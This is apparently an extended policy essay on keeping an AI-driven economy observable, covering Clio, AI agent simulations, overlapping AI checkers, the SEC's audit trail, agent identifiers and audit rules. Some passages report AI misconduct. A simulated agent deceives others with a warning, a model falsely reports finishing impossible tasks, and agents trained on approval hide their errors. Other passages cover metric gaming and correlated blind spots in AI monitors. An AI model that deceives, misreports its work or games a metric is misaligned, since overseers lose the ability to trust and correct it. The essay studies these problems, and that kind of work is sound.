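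Company data are quicker and more detailed, but the companies control them. Researchers can't publish ADP's payroll records, and ADP may review the Stanford team's papers to prevent the release of confidential information. ADP also helps fund the team's laboratory. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) gives the public monthly results from these records, but outsiders can't check the results against the records themselves.

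AI companies' own models also supply some of the measurements. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' main exposure ratings come partly from GPT-4. To tell whether people use AI to replace work or to assist with it, they rely on labels that Claude gave to conversations with Claude. Anthropic's figure for how much of its research Claude "leads" also relies on Claude rating itself. If Claude always overrated itself by the same factor, the steep rise during 2026 would still reflect a real increase. But if newer models give higher ratings than older ones for the same work, part of the rise would come from the change of model, just as part of the rise in the Census Bureau's figure came from a change in the question.

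### More output, less wellbeing

Even perfect figures on AI use and employment wouldn't show whether people were better off. Governments usually judge the economy by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces, and GDP can grow while most people gain nothing.

In a hypothetical town, 100 people each earn $40,000, or $4 million in total. One of them automates a local industry and earns an extra $1 million, while fifty others end up in worse jobs and earn $10,000 less each. The town's total income rises 12.5 percent to $4.5 million, even though half its people earn 25 percent less.

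Economists often assume that doubling anyone's income does them about the same amount of good, whether they start rich or poor. On that assumption, the owner gains the equivalent of 4.7 doublings, while the fifty people who lost out together lose the equivalent of almost 21, so the town is worse off even though it produces more. Growth makes it possible to compensate everyone who lost out, but doesn't ensure that this happens. A $500,000 tax on the owner would pay for the compensation and still leave the owner with half the gain.

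GDP also leaves out things without a price, such as clean water, free time, or a person at the welfare office who can correct a mistake. In the hollow economy that Catalini and colleagues describe, much of the measured output isn't useful to anyone.

### Making companies report

One proposed remedy is to make employers report how AI affects their workforce. In November 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor how many people they laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many posts they left unfilled for the same reason.

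Counting empty posts is sensible, because most of the change so far has come through hiring. But counting those left empty "because of AI" requires employers to identify a cause that economists with millions of records can't. A manager who hires two juniors instead of five may have been thinking about AI, interest rates and a lost customer.

Whether a company attributes layoffs to AI will also depend on what it gains by doing so. A firm can blame AI for layoffs it would have made anyway if it wants to impress investors, or blame the economy if it fears bad publicity or a future tax on automation. New York State added a box about automation to its layoff notices in March 2025, and according to early press reports, no company had ticked it. By Goodhart's law, the answers would become even less reliable as soon as anything valuable depended on them.

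The government would do better to ask companies for facts and let statisticians work out the causes. A company could report how many people it hired and lost, by age and occupation, along with which AI systems it used and for what tasks. Employers already give tax authorities much of the hiring and departure data, and lying about it is risky. Statisticians could then compare similar firms that adopted AI at different times, as the Copilot study tried to do. Small firms would find this reporting a burden, so the government might ask only a sample of them.

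Usage data from AI companies would complement public statistics on wellbeing. University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining* quotes a call for detailed data on AI use at work for this purpose. A statistical agency could require all large AI companies to count the same things in the same way, much as common definitions helped British advertisers trace their money. It should also sample conversations, with names removed, and label them itself. Otherwise, a company under pressure to show that its product helps workers could change what counts as helping. Usage data still wouldn't show whether the work was good or whether anyone read it.

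### Measures beyond GDP

In the 2024 Pact for the Future, United Nations member states asked for a small number of indicators that any country could use alongside GDP. In May 2025 the Secretary-General appointed a group of experts, led by the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig, to recommend them. The group was due to make its recommendations during the General Assembly session that ended in September 2026.

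In the imaginary town, an ordinary statistic would be enough to show that something was wrong. Median income, the amount that half the people earn more than and half earn less than, falls from $40,000 to $35,000 while total income rises. Most governments already publish median income, so they could give it as much attention as GDP without waiting for international agreement.

But a mayor whose re-election depended on the median could restore it to $40,000 by giving $10,000 to one of the fifty people who lost out. Then 49 people would be on $30,000, 50 would be on $40,000 and one would be very rich. The other 49 people who lost out would be no better off. An AI system told to raise the median as cheaply as possible would find this solution at once.

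Publishing several measures makes such tricks harder. If the town also reported how many people had become poorer, the mayor's payment would lower that number only from 50 to 49. Asking people how satisfied they are with their lives would add information that income figures lack, but these surveys depend on the respondents being people rather than AI systems, and on their answering honestly. With a long list of measures, though, a government can pick whichever looks best that year.

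A measure is most reliable when nobody's pay or budget depends directly on it. When English hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours, many patients left the department just before the deadline. The target did shorten waits, but the official figure became a poor guide to the quality of care. A separate patient survey, with no reward attached, could have shown whether treatment had also improved.

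Changing the questions regularly would also make them harder to game, but it would break the series, as happened with the Census Bureau's survey. An agency could keep a fixed set of questions for comparing years and ask a random part of the sample some new questions each year. If the fixed measures kept improving while the new ones got worse, that would be a reason to investigate.

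## Using AI to read what people no longer can

An agency investigating a case may find more records than its staff could read in years. AI could read them instead, which is the best reason to doubt that automation will leave people unable to monitor society and the economy.

### The case for a more legible society

Most of what a modern society writes down goes unread. Few tenants read the whole lease, and a regulator with ten inspectors can't read a million files. The choice is therefore often between having an AI read a document and having no one read it.

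AI reading is also very cheap. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that sorts and summarises people's conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 1,667 hours, or 42 working weeks. Even if a document cost a hundred times as much to process as a conversation, an AI system could go through the Robodebt inquiry's roughly 958,000 documents for about $47,000.

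AI might also ease a trade-off that Scott described. States made people legible by making them uniform, but a language model can work with records that haven't been standardised. It could recognise that the road one town calls Guilford Road is the same road another town calls Durham Road, without anybody renaming it Route 77. A ministry that could read every complaint, instead of only counting them, would also keep more of the local knowledge that Hayek thought planners could never gather.

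One reply to Christiano's 2019 story was that capable AI would also strengthen human reasoning. A voter could ask it for the evidence behind a campaign claim, or have it compare a party's promises with its votes in parliament. If AI helps people see through manipulation as much as it helps others manipulate them, the decline he described might not begin.

This is a good reply, but success at informing voters is still hard to measure, which was Christiano's original reason for worry. If the developer judges such an assistant by customer satisfaction instead, the assistant may learn to tell people what they like to hear.

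### How an AI summary is made

Clio first uses a model to note a few facts about each conversation, such as what the user wanted. Software turns these facts into a list of numbers, which are similar for similar requests, and uses the numbers to group the conversations. A model then reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a short summary. Clio arranges thousands of these groups under broader headings, so an analyst can start with "writing assistance" and work down to people who want help with a dark comedy.

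To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio put 94 percent of them under the right broad heading, compared with 5 percent for random guessing.

A system this accurate can still badly miscount a small category. Suppose a regulator has a million complaints under 20 headings, and 10,000 of them are about a dangerous heater. If the system misplaces 6 percent of the complaints under every heading and scatters them evenly among the others, it misses 600 heater complaints and wrongly adds about 3,100 others. It then reports about 12,500 heater complaints, a quarter too many. Real mistakes may not scatter evenly. Tamkin and colleagues warn that the model can miss sarcasm and slang, and artificial conversations probably contain less of both than real ones.

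Clio is most useful for finding patterns that don't show up in any single record. In one case it grouped many accounts that were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated and found that the accounts were working together. A tax office might use the same method to find five hundred differently worded invoices for the same fictitious service.

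The method is much worse at finding a single disastrous record, because it looks for things that occur many times. Tamkin and colleagues add that it can't prove something is absent, and they treat its results as leads to investigate further.

Protecting privacy also removes information that a regulator might need. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of Clio's privacy weaknesses, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of too few. At that threshold, if 30 people in the village below the coffee farm asked a chatbot about the same stomach illness, no analyst would see the pattern. *CLIOPATRA* is about privacy, not accuracy, so it doesn't independently confirm the 94 percent figure, which comes from Clio's developers.

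### An AI anthropologist

AI can also describe how a whole group behaves. For *TerraLingua* (2026), researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin built small artificial societies and had another AI system study them. Each society started with 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid. The agents had to find food, and they could give each other energy, steal it, have offspring, and leave notes for others to find. No agent lived longer than 100 turns.

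The researchers ran eight versions of this world, five times each. A single run could produce thousands of notes, so they gave the logs to an "AI Anthropologist" built on Claude. It labelled events and habits, such as thefts, alliances and sharing, and had to support each label with an exact quotation. In a second pass, it checked the labels against the logs and corrected mistakes. It also traced which notes drew on earlier ones.

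In one version, agents could write notes but couldn't read any. These societies survived for about 2,250 turns on average, compared with 1,670 in the standard version, but they built up much less shared knowledge. Their longest chain of notes that drew on earlier notes averaged 51 links, compared with 175. The agents also took energy from one another far more often. Readable records seem to have helped the agents cooperate, although they didn't help the societies last longer.

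The AI Anthropologist had two advantages that an investigator of a real company would lack. It could see the agents' private notes to themselves as well as their messages. One agent publicly warned that food was scarce in the south, but wrote in its private reasoning that it meant the warning to keep others away. The agents also didn't know how anyone would judge them, so they couldn't adapt. A company that learned which phrases an AI auditor flags would soon stop writing them, as Goodhart's law predicts.

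Some of the results also depend on the AI reader's judgement. Ordinary software can count turns and notes, but Claude decided what counted as altruism or a cultural norm. It recorded the most cultural norms per community in the societies where nobody could read the notes, which doesn't fit well with the claim that shared notes sustain a culture. *TerraLingua* suggests that those norms didn't last, which may be right, but a sceptic would have to check the logs.

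The researchers published their data, so a sceptic can do this. They also compared the AI's analyses with human assessments. A regulator would have to repeat that comparison on its own files, because accuracy about simulated agents looking for food is weak evidence of accuracy about a bank's loans.

### Forms that fit in a few words

Another approach is to make the activity easier to describe. In *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks*, Auber (2026) gave each of 25 AI agents a square of 20 by 20 pixels in a picture that all of them could see. When the agents had no goal and no limits, each drew something elaborate, and the whole picture was an incoherent collage.

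Auber then set a word limit. An agent could draw what it liked if it could describe the forms emerging across the whole picture within that limit. Otherwise, it had to copy a neighbour. In a session with nine agents, the forms became simpler and started to merge.

The copying rule alone might explain this result, since agents that copy their neighbours make a picture more uniform whether or not anyone can describe it. Auber could test this by having another group copy equally often but at random moments. The sessions lasted about an hour, and Auber calls them exploratory.

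A comparable rule for a bank might let its AI agents write any loan contract they can explain to the customer in 200 words, and require a standard contract otherwise. Customers could compare offers more easily, and an auditor would have fewer kinds of contract to learn. But a fisherman with a seasonal income might lose the unusual repayment schedule that suited him. The Prussian foresters made a similar tradeoff when they planted forests to match their tables. The bank could also stay within 200 words by leaving out a fee, so somebody would still have to compare the explanation with the contract.

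In a later phase, Auber removed the budget and had a separate agent score the picture on how complex it was to produce compared with how simple it was to describe. Some agents misunderstood and drew plain circles. Others completed half-finished shapes, and together they produced a cat drinking milk. A detailed cat takes fewer words to describe than an irregular blob, because everyone knows what a cat is. A long contract can also be easy to follow if its structure is familiar, so requiring familiar forms might help a regulator more than requiring short ones.

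### When checkers miss the same faults

Adding a second AI reader to catch the first one's mistakes helps less the more their mistakes overlap. Suppose 1,000 contracts each contain a fault, and each reader misses 10 percent of them. Together they will miss about 10 faults if their errors are independent, but 100 if they both miss the same ones.

| Share of the first checker's misses that the second also misses | Faults both miss | Faults only one finds |
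|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 10 | 180 |
| 50% | 50 | 100 |
| 100% (identical) | 100 | 0 |

If each checker misses 10 percent of the faults, two independent checkers together miss 1 percent, while two identical ones still miss 10 percent. Because the identical checkers never disagree, a manager who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would trust them more than the independent pair, even though they miss more faults.

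Disagreement between two monitoring systems can show where one of them is wrong. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score conversations for harmful content and compared its scores with those of Anthropic's existing safety filters. Where the two differed, they found that the filters had flagged harmless requests for help with job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had missed some sexual content. But this method can't reveal conversations that both systems misjudge in the same way.

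In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute apply this reasoning to AI agents that research whether the next generation of AI is safe. They argue that such agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if none of them was trying to deceive anyone.

One reason is that copies of a model share their training and therefore many of their errors. Suppose ten papers all conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, it could be as high as one in five. The overall assessment can therefore be far too confident even if nobody made a mistake in any single paper.

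Another reason is that training on human approval tends to leave the mistakes that people don't notice. Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 mistakes, and reviewers would spot 90 of them. Training removes 80 of those 90. The reports are now much better, but reviewers catch only half of the remaining 20 mistakes. If the agent then writes ten times as many reports, 100 mistakes get past the reviewers instead of 10.

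The Gradient Institute has raised a similar concern about workplaces that use many agents, where agents built on the same or similar models can share weaknesses and fail together. Auber's experiments have this problem too, because the agents that drew the picture and those that judged it all used the same model. Auber suggests using a judge from a different model family.

Buying checkers from different companies should help, but models trained on much of the same text may still miss the same faults. A buyer could measure this by planting 100 known faults and counting how many both checkers miss. The test covers only the kinds of fault somebody thought to plant.

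Human experts share blind spots as well. Bowkis and colleagues cite nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance, the aether, until experiments helped to correct them. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about AI safety because the decisive experiment there might be releasing a dangerous system. Their argument is weaker for a lender, which finds out whether borrowers repay, or a welfare agency, which can ask for payslips.

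Their paper also makes an argument without testing how often checkers fail together. They concede that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. In one test by OpenAI, its model GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing impossible programming tasks 29 percent of the time. Anyone could have caught those false reports by running the code.

One proposed solution is to have two AI systems debate in front of a person until their disagreement comes down to a single point that the person can judge. Bowkis and colleagues argue that experts will still disagree on some of those points, and that existing methods don't explain how to combine many uncertain findings that depend on one another. Unless these problems are solved, people could end up like the inspectors in Christiano's 2021 story, unable to tell which auditors are right.

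### Who gets the clearer view

Even a perfect AI reader would mainly help with the third of the four conditions, understanding the records. It would probably have shortened the investigation of the flash crash. It would have helped British advertisers less, because their main obstacle was getting the records. It would also have helped Robodebt's critics less, because they already understood what was wrong with the scheme.

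AI therefore reveals the most to whoever already holds the records. An insurer could use AI to read 100,000 claims and learn which kinds of refusal letter make people give up. A customer using the same AI system can give it only her own policy and letter. She may understand her case better than before but still know less about the insurer than it knows about her.

Some Anthropic staff can see more through Clio than the public can. The results that Anthropic publishes leave out identifying details and business customers. The public can learn from them that people ask Claude to interpret their dreams, but not which decisions companies have handed over to it. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

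There is good reason for this, since Anthropic couldn't stop a network of abusive accounts without knowing which accounts were in it. Tamkin and colleagues also say that the company doesn't punish anyone automatically based on Clio's groups alone. But users have no similar way to see what Anthropic does.

A government could use the same technology on its citizens. At Clio's price, sorting one conversation a day from each of ten million people would cost about $4,900 a day. Reading that much used to take many officials, who were expensive and might refuse the work or tell others about it. When Amsterdam's statistics office mapped the city's Jewish residents, it could use only what was already in its registers, but an AI system could infer a person's religion or politics from ordinary messages.

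In *Seeing Like a Data Structure* (2024), the computer scientist Barath Raghavan and the security expert Bruce Schneier extend Scott's argument to software, describing how people come to fit their lives to the categories that databases can hold. AI that copes with untidy records could relieve some of the pressure to fit those categories. But the untidiness also protected people from taxes, conscription and control. If AI lets the state read everything as it is, people lose that protection and still can't see any more of what the state does.

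### What an AI reader would need

For AI to restore accountability, the people affected need an AI system that acts on their behalf and has access to more than one person's files. They could provide some of that access by pooling their records. If 5,000 customers of an insurer gave their refusal letters to a consumer group, the group's AI system might find that the insurer had used the same dubious clause against all of them. The group would then need a regulator or a court that was required to respond.

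People also need ways to check the AI that reads for them. Exact quotations, like those the AI Anthropologist had to give, let a person confirm what the AI found but not what it overlooked. A research proposal by Bowkis and colleagues could help people check for omissions. They suggest condensing a large body of research into a few new results, then scoring these by how well a separate AI agent can use them to predict the original conclusions. A regulator could test a summary of complaints the same way, by asking someone who had read only the summary to predict the contents of a random sample of the complaints.

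The most important check may be to read some of the files that the AI system has cleared. If staff inspect 300 of them at random and find no faults, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the cleared files are faulty. This holds whether there are 10,000 files or a million, so staff don't have to inspect more files as the amount of automated work grows. However, more people could be harmed as the total rises, because 1 percent of a million files is 10,000.

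The calculation also holds only if the staff can recognise a faulty file. If AI has handled every claim for ten years, they may no longer be able to. An agency could maintain that skill by having people decide a small random share of cases from scratch before they see the AI system's answer. Differences between their decisions and the system's would also show where the system, or the staff, had started to go wrong.

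## Rules on records, identity, access and audit

An AI system can read only the records that somebody has kept and will hand over. Governments can make both compulsory, and the United States has made a very thorough attempt to do so for its stock market. After the flash crash, the SEC ordered the exchanges and the brokerage industry's own supervisory body to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a single database of every order to buy or sell shares and share options. Brokers have to report their orders to it. The CAT took twelve years to complete, and in late 2026 the SEC was still working out who should run it and who should pay for it.

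### Every order in the stock market

Suppose an investor asks her broker to buy 1,000 shares, and the broker sends 600 to one exchange and 400 to another. The first exchange finds a seller but the second doesn't, so the broker cancels the remaining 400. The broker and the exchanges report separately to the CAT on every step, from the arrival of the order to the trade and the cancellation. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), software can link these reports using the identifiers in them, so a regulator can follow an order from beginning to end. Another code stands for the investor, which lets the regulator see what else she traded, including through other brokers.

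Most of this information existed in 2010, but it was scattered. FINRA, the industry body that supervises American brokers, ran the main earlier audit trail for shares, which covered brokers' orders but not activity on the exchanges (FINRA, 2026). FINRA had to obtain each exchange's records under a separate agreement and convert them to a common format, much as PwC had to when it traced the British advertisers' money.

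The SEC adopted the rule in July 2012 and in November 2016 approved the exchanges' plan for carrying it out. The exchanges reported in July 2024 that the CAT was complete. The plan had allowed for 58 billion records per trading day, but in 2024 the CAT took in about 611 billion a day, or 154 trillion over the year. Its 2025 budget was more than $248 million, compared with the roughly $55.8 million a year the SEC had expected.

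The cost per million records fell from about $3.80 in the original estimates to about $1.60, based on the 2025 budget and the 2024 volume. The total cost rose because computers produced so many more records. The market's data feed carried 8.8 billion price quotes for options on a typical day in January 2017, and 243.8 billion by March 2025. AI agents could swell any log of their activity in the same way, since an agent can ask for a thousand quotes almost as easily as for one.

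FINRA blames the CAT's troubles largely on how its owners make decisions. FINRA and the exchanges have 28 votes between them, and important decisions need 19. Exchanges under common ownership vote together, so two groups can be enough to block a decision. FINRA has only one vote and wants the arrangement changed, but the record supports its complaint. Eleven years after the first proposal for funding the CAT, there was still no permanent agreement on who pays.

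An appeals court added to the delay in July 2025 when it threw out the SEC's funding model, mainly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* describes the temporary replacement, which splits the cost of each trade's records equally among the buyer's broker, the seller's broker, and the exchange or other body responsible.

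On 20 November 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed to take direct control of the database and pay for it with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would keep reporting substantially the same information. The public can comment for 60 days after the proposal is officially published, so the old arrangement still applies as of December 2026. Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail* had reported that the change was unlikely before late 2027.

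### Whether it has shortened any investigations

The SEC has credited CAT data in at least three cases. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for tighter financial regulation, lists them in a letter defending the database. In the largest case, an employee of an asset manager tipped off an associate about the firm's coming trades, and the two made at least $47 million. The SEC brought that case in December 2022, so the CAT was useful before it was complete.

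A smaller case shows more clearly what the CAT adds. Zachary Stevenson made over $380,000 by placing orders in thinly traded shares to move the price, trading at the new price, and then cancelling the orders. The SEC's older system for requesting data covers only completed trades, so it would not show his cancelled orders. Investigators could have asked his brokers for the missing records, but they would first have had to identify those brokers, because he used several and some of the accounts were in other people's names.

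Better Markets gives no figure for the time saved in any of these cases, and one would be hard to produce because nobody carried out the same investigations without the database.

A second flash crash would be a better test of these rules. After the 2010 crash, regulators took 147 days to publish their final report and spent part of that time collecting and matching records. FINRA and the exchanges must now deliver linked order histories by 8 a.m. on the fifth trading day after a trade, according to Katten's *Declawing The CAT* (2025). That could well save weeks or months, but it would do less to shorten a dispute over what the records mean, which lasted years after the 2010 crash.

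Although the CAT was a direct response to the 2010 crash, it also leaves out the E-Mini, where the crash began, because the E-Mini is a futures contract. Investigators would still have to combine the SEC's records with those of the futures market.

Time limits on storage could also hinder enforcement. In 2025 the SEC allowed the CAT's operator to delete data after five years instead of six. Better Markets says that the SEC has since allowed it to delete everything older than three years, although prosecutors and regulators generally have five years to bring a securities fraud case. American authorities took almost five years to charge Navinder Singh Sarao over his trading on the day of the flash crash. If he had traded shares instead of futures, and a three-year limit had applied, the operator could have deleted the CAT's records of that day almost two years before the charges.

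XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026) reports that the SEC's March 2026 changes also limited functions that regulators rarely used. The SEC has reason to cut back, since there is little point in paying for records nobody will read, even if AI makes reading them cheaper. But how much regulators use the records in a quiet year is a poor guide to what investigators will want after a crash. A cheaper compromise would be to keep everything for a short time, then keep full records only for unusual days and a random sample of ordinary ones.

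### Who can look at the records

The CAT was originally going to hold investors' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. Two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, compared it to something from a "dystopian surveillance state". *The SEC Must Not Kill The CAT* (Schiffrin, 2025) quotes this remark and rejects it. The SEC gave up on collecting social security numbers in 2020. In February 2025 it stopped requiring names, addresses and birth years for American investors, and in January 2026 it let the exchanges remove those already in the database.

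Schiffrin, who works for Better Markets, replies that brokers and exchanges already held all this information. That answers only part of the objection, because combining the records makes them more dangerous in the wrong hands as well as more useful to regulators. A thief who breaks into a central database could get the records of every broker's customers instead of just one broker's. Officials can also search it for people they have no particular reason to suspect.

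There is some evidence that the SEC can't always keep its own files secure. In May 2025 the son of an SEC employee posted a screenshot of the agency's case management system on X, showing non-public details of an investigation. The American Securities Association, an industry group that has sued over the CAT, cites the leak as evidence of a wider weakness, according to InvestmentNews' *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT*. But the leak came from a different system, and the group's members would benefit from a smaller CAT.

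The code that replaces the investor's name looks like a good compromise. A regulator can still see that one customer placed suspicious orders through four brokers. To learn who the customer is, the regulator has to ask a broker, which takes longer but makes it harder to browse people's finances out of curiosity. Better Markets objects that the extra step will let some lawbreakers escape. Regulators could test this by counting how many investigations stall while they wait for a name.

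Ordinary investors can't see CAT data, and neither can companies that want to challenge the conclusions the SEC draws from it. In *Government in the Dark*, SIFMA complains that the SEC used the data to design new trading rules without letting the public check it, even in anonymised form. SIFMA represents the securities industry, which opposed some of those rules, but the complaint is fair, because the CAT lets regulators see the market more clearly than anyone else can. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* reports that the November proposal would limit use of the data to authorised regulatory staff, so investors and companies still couldn't see it.

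### Identifying AI agents

Stock trades are unusually easy to record because they come in a few standard forms and nearly all go through licensed brokers and exchanges. AI agents can do a large share of what people do with computers, and nobody needs a licence to run one, so a central database of everything they do seems impractical. A more modest approach is to leave the records with the companies involved and ensure that investigators can find and connect them.

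The AI governance researcher Alan Chan and colleagues have worked out much of this approach. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) considers identifiers for agents, monitoring while they work, and logs of what they did. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) compares an agent's identifier to that of a particular Boeing 747, which an investigator can use to find that plane's history and other planes of the same type. An agent's identifier could be used to find its safety certificates, its past incidents and somebody who can shut it down. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds ways to tie an agent to a person or company legally responsible for it.

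Suppose a bakery owner tells an agent to buy 5,000 cardboard boxes for no more than $1,500. The table shows what such a system might record.

| Step | Record | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| The owner gives the instruction | Her words, the spending limit and her approval | The owner and the company running the agent |
| The agent compares offers | The pages it read and the offers it rejected | The company running the agent, and the owner if she asks |
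| The agent places the order | Its identifier, the product, the price and the delivery date | The owner and the seller |
| The bank pays | The amount and the account holder | The owner and the bank, while the seller sees only the payment |
| The boxes arrive | The delivery and any complaint | The owner and the seller, and a court if they can't agree |

The boxes then fall apart in the rain. The owner can use the order record to find the seller, and her agent's log to check whether the product page had a warning about damp. Her complaint is about her agent if the warning was there, and about the seller if the seller's agent left it out.

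The chain can break at several points. Her agent may have hired a second agent to compare the offers, and that agent's log may record only which seller it recommended. If one of the agents runs on somebody's own computer, there may be no company that kept a log. An identifier can also lead to a shell company. If a purchase passes through six companies and each keeps a usable record 95 percent of the time, an investigator can follow only about 74 percent of such purchases from start to finish (0.95⁶).

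Even a complete chain of records would show a successful purchase at a good price, because the owner never mentioned rain. The records help her work out what happened only after somebody notices the wet boxes.

Identifiers would also do little about the pricing agents in Fish and colleagues' experiments, which overcharged without making any agreement that could appear in the records.

An agent can be identified without revealing its owner to everyone. The seller could see only that a bank backs the purchase, while the bank knows the owner's name and gives it to a court if necessary. The CAT similarly uses a code to represent each investor. The agent would also need a new identifier for each purchase, or sellers could compare records and work out how much the bakery usually pays.

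Payment companies are building parts of such a system, because they need to know whether a customer approved what an agent bought. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which it announced in September 2025 with more than 60 other companies, uses digitally signed records of what the customer asked for and what the agent put in the basket. The next month, Visa introduced a protocol that helps shops tell approved shopping agents from other automated visitors. These tools can settle a dispute over whether the owner authorised the $1,500, but they weren't designed to help a government monitor what agents are doing across the economy.

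Banks and shops could get most agents to carry identifiers by refusing to deal with those that don't. But the cost of keeping records might fall heavily on small firms. If proper logs cost $20,000 a year, a company with $100 million in sales would spend 0.02 percent of its sales on them, while a bakery with $500,000 in sales would spend 4 percent. The law could avoid this by requiring the company that runs the agent to keep the logs, since it can spread the cost over thousands of customers. That company would then have a detailed record of what its customers buy, so the law would also have to limit how it uses the information.

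### What regulators and researchers can demand

The EU's AI Act is the broadest law on records kept by AI systems, but its main logging duty hasn't taken effect. The duty requires companies to design "high-risk" systems, including those for hiring and credit scoring, to log events automatically. It was due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

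Regulators will be able to demand these logs, which they need because a pattern shows up only across thousands of applicants. A rejected applicant won't have a right to the log, but the Act gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain decisions. For someone like CK, the explanation is probably more useful than the log.

The minimum storage period is six months, which seems very short. CK waited three years for the EU's highest court to rule. A company that knows about a dispute will normally have to keep the relevant records, but nobody will have told it to keep other applicants' records. If a regulator suspected two years later that a lender had been turning away good customers, the lender could have lawfully deleted most of the evidence, unless another law required it to keep the records longer.

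The high-risk category also leaves out much of what could make an automated economy hard to follow. It covers a system that decides who gets a loan, but generally not one that sets the price of a sofa or buys boxes for a bakery. Lawmakers had good reason to start with decisions that can ruin someone's life, but the price spiral between two online shops involved no such decision, and thousands of similar interactions could together matter a great deal.

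Article 40 of another EU law, the Digital Services Act, lets approved outside researchers choose which internal data to request from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern risks to society, and the researchers must be independent of commercial interests and able to protect the data. A platform can object that a request would expose trade secrets, but it must then suggest other data that would serve the purpose, and a national regulator decides.

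This handles trade secrets better than letting the company decide. It resembles the EU court's answer in CK's case, which was to show the secret material to a regulator or judge. Regulators have also shown some willingness to enforce researchers' rights. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to its public data.

Article 40 doesn't cover most companies that use AI agents, because they don't run very large platforms. Giving researchers a similar right to study large lenders, insurers or AI companies would help them find problems that no regulator had thought of. In the Robodebt case, a statistician with access to a sample of debts could have compared averaged incomes with payslips. Such a study might not have stopped the scheme, since ministers had already ignored plenty of criticism, but it would have made the error rate harder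 to deny.

### Auditors that companies choose

State legislators in the United States have taken up AI audits through SB 315 in Illinois and two bills introduced in California in 2025. The original version of California's SB 813 would have let the state authorise private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits. The other California bill, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to register with the state and would give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

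Certification makes it much easier for a customer to judge an AI system, as long as the certificate is reliable. But a developer that can choose between several certifiers may pick the least demanding. Giving certified developers protection from lawsuits makes this worse, because they then gain from the certificate even if the check was poor. A register of auditors could help exclude bad ones, but those on it would still have a reason to please whoever pays them.

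An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there had been choosing and paying the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. Pollution is easier to measure than the safety of an AI system, so repeat measurements may not work as well for AI, but random assignment and central payment don't depend on how easy the measurement is.

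The federal government has left the choice of auditor to the companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. It fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), and has four layers:

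1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, for example to stop them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that they do not yet share an auditor or a testing method. Two companies could therefore both pass their audits even if one faced a much harder test.

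The reports go to the board committee, so the accord mainly helps an AI company's own directors understand the company. This has some value, because in Critch's account of the production web, the trouble begins when boards stop asking their AI chief executives for explanations. But the four layers don't include a regulator or entitle customers or citizens to see the auditor's findings. If directors ignored a bad report, outsiders might never hear of it. And because the accord concerns the safety of the models, it wouldn't show how many loan decisions or purchases companies had handed over to them.

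The Trump administration has separately set up a group of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. According to Crowell & Moring, the group has 120 days from its announcement on 4 October, so its report is due around the start of February 2027.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators from other organisations inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

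An embedded evaluator could learn things that an auditor who visits once a year would miss. The auditor sees what the company has prepared, while an evaluator who works there can hear about a strange result on the day it happens and ask for the log before anyone edits it. OpenAI took a week to link its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face, and an embedded evaluator with access to the logs might have shortened that time.

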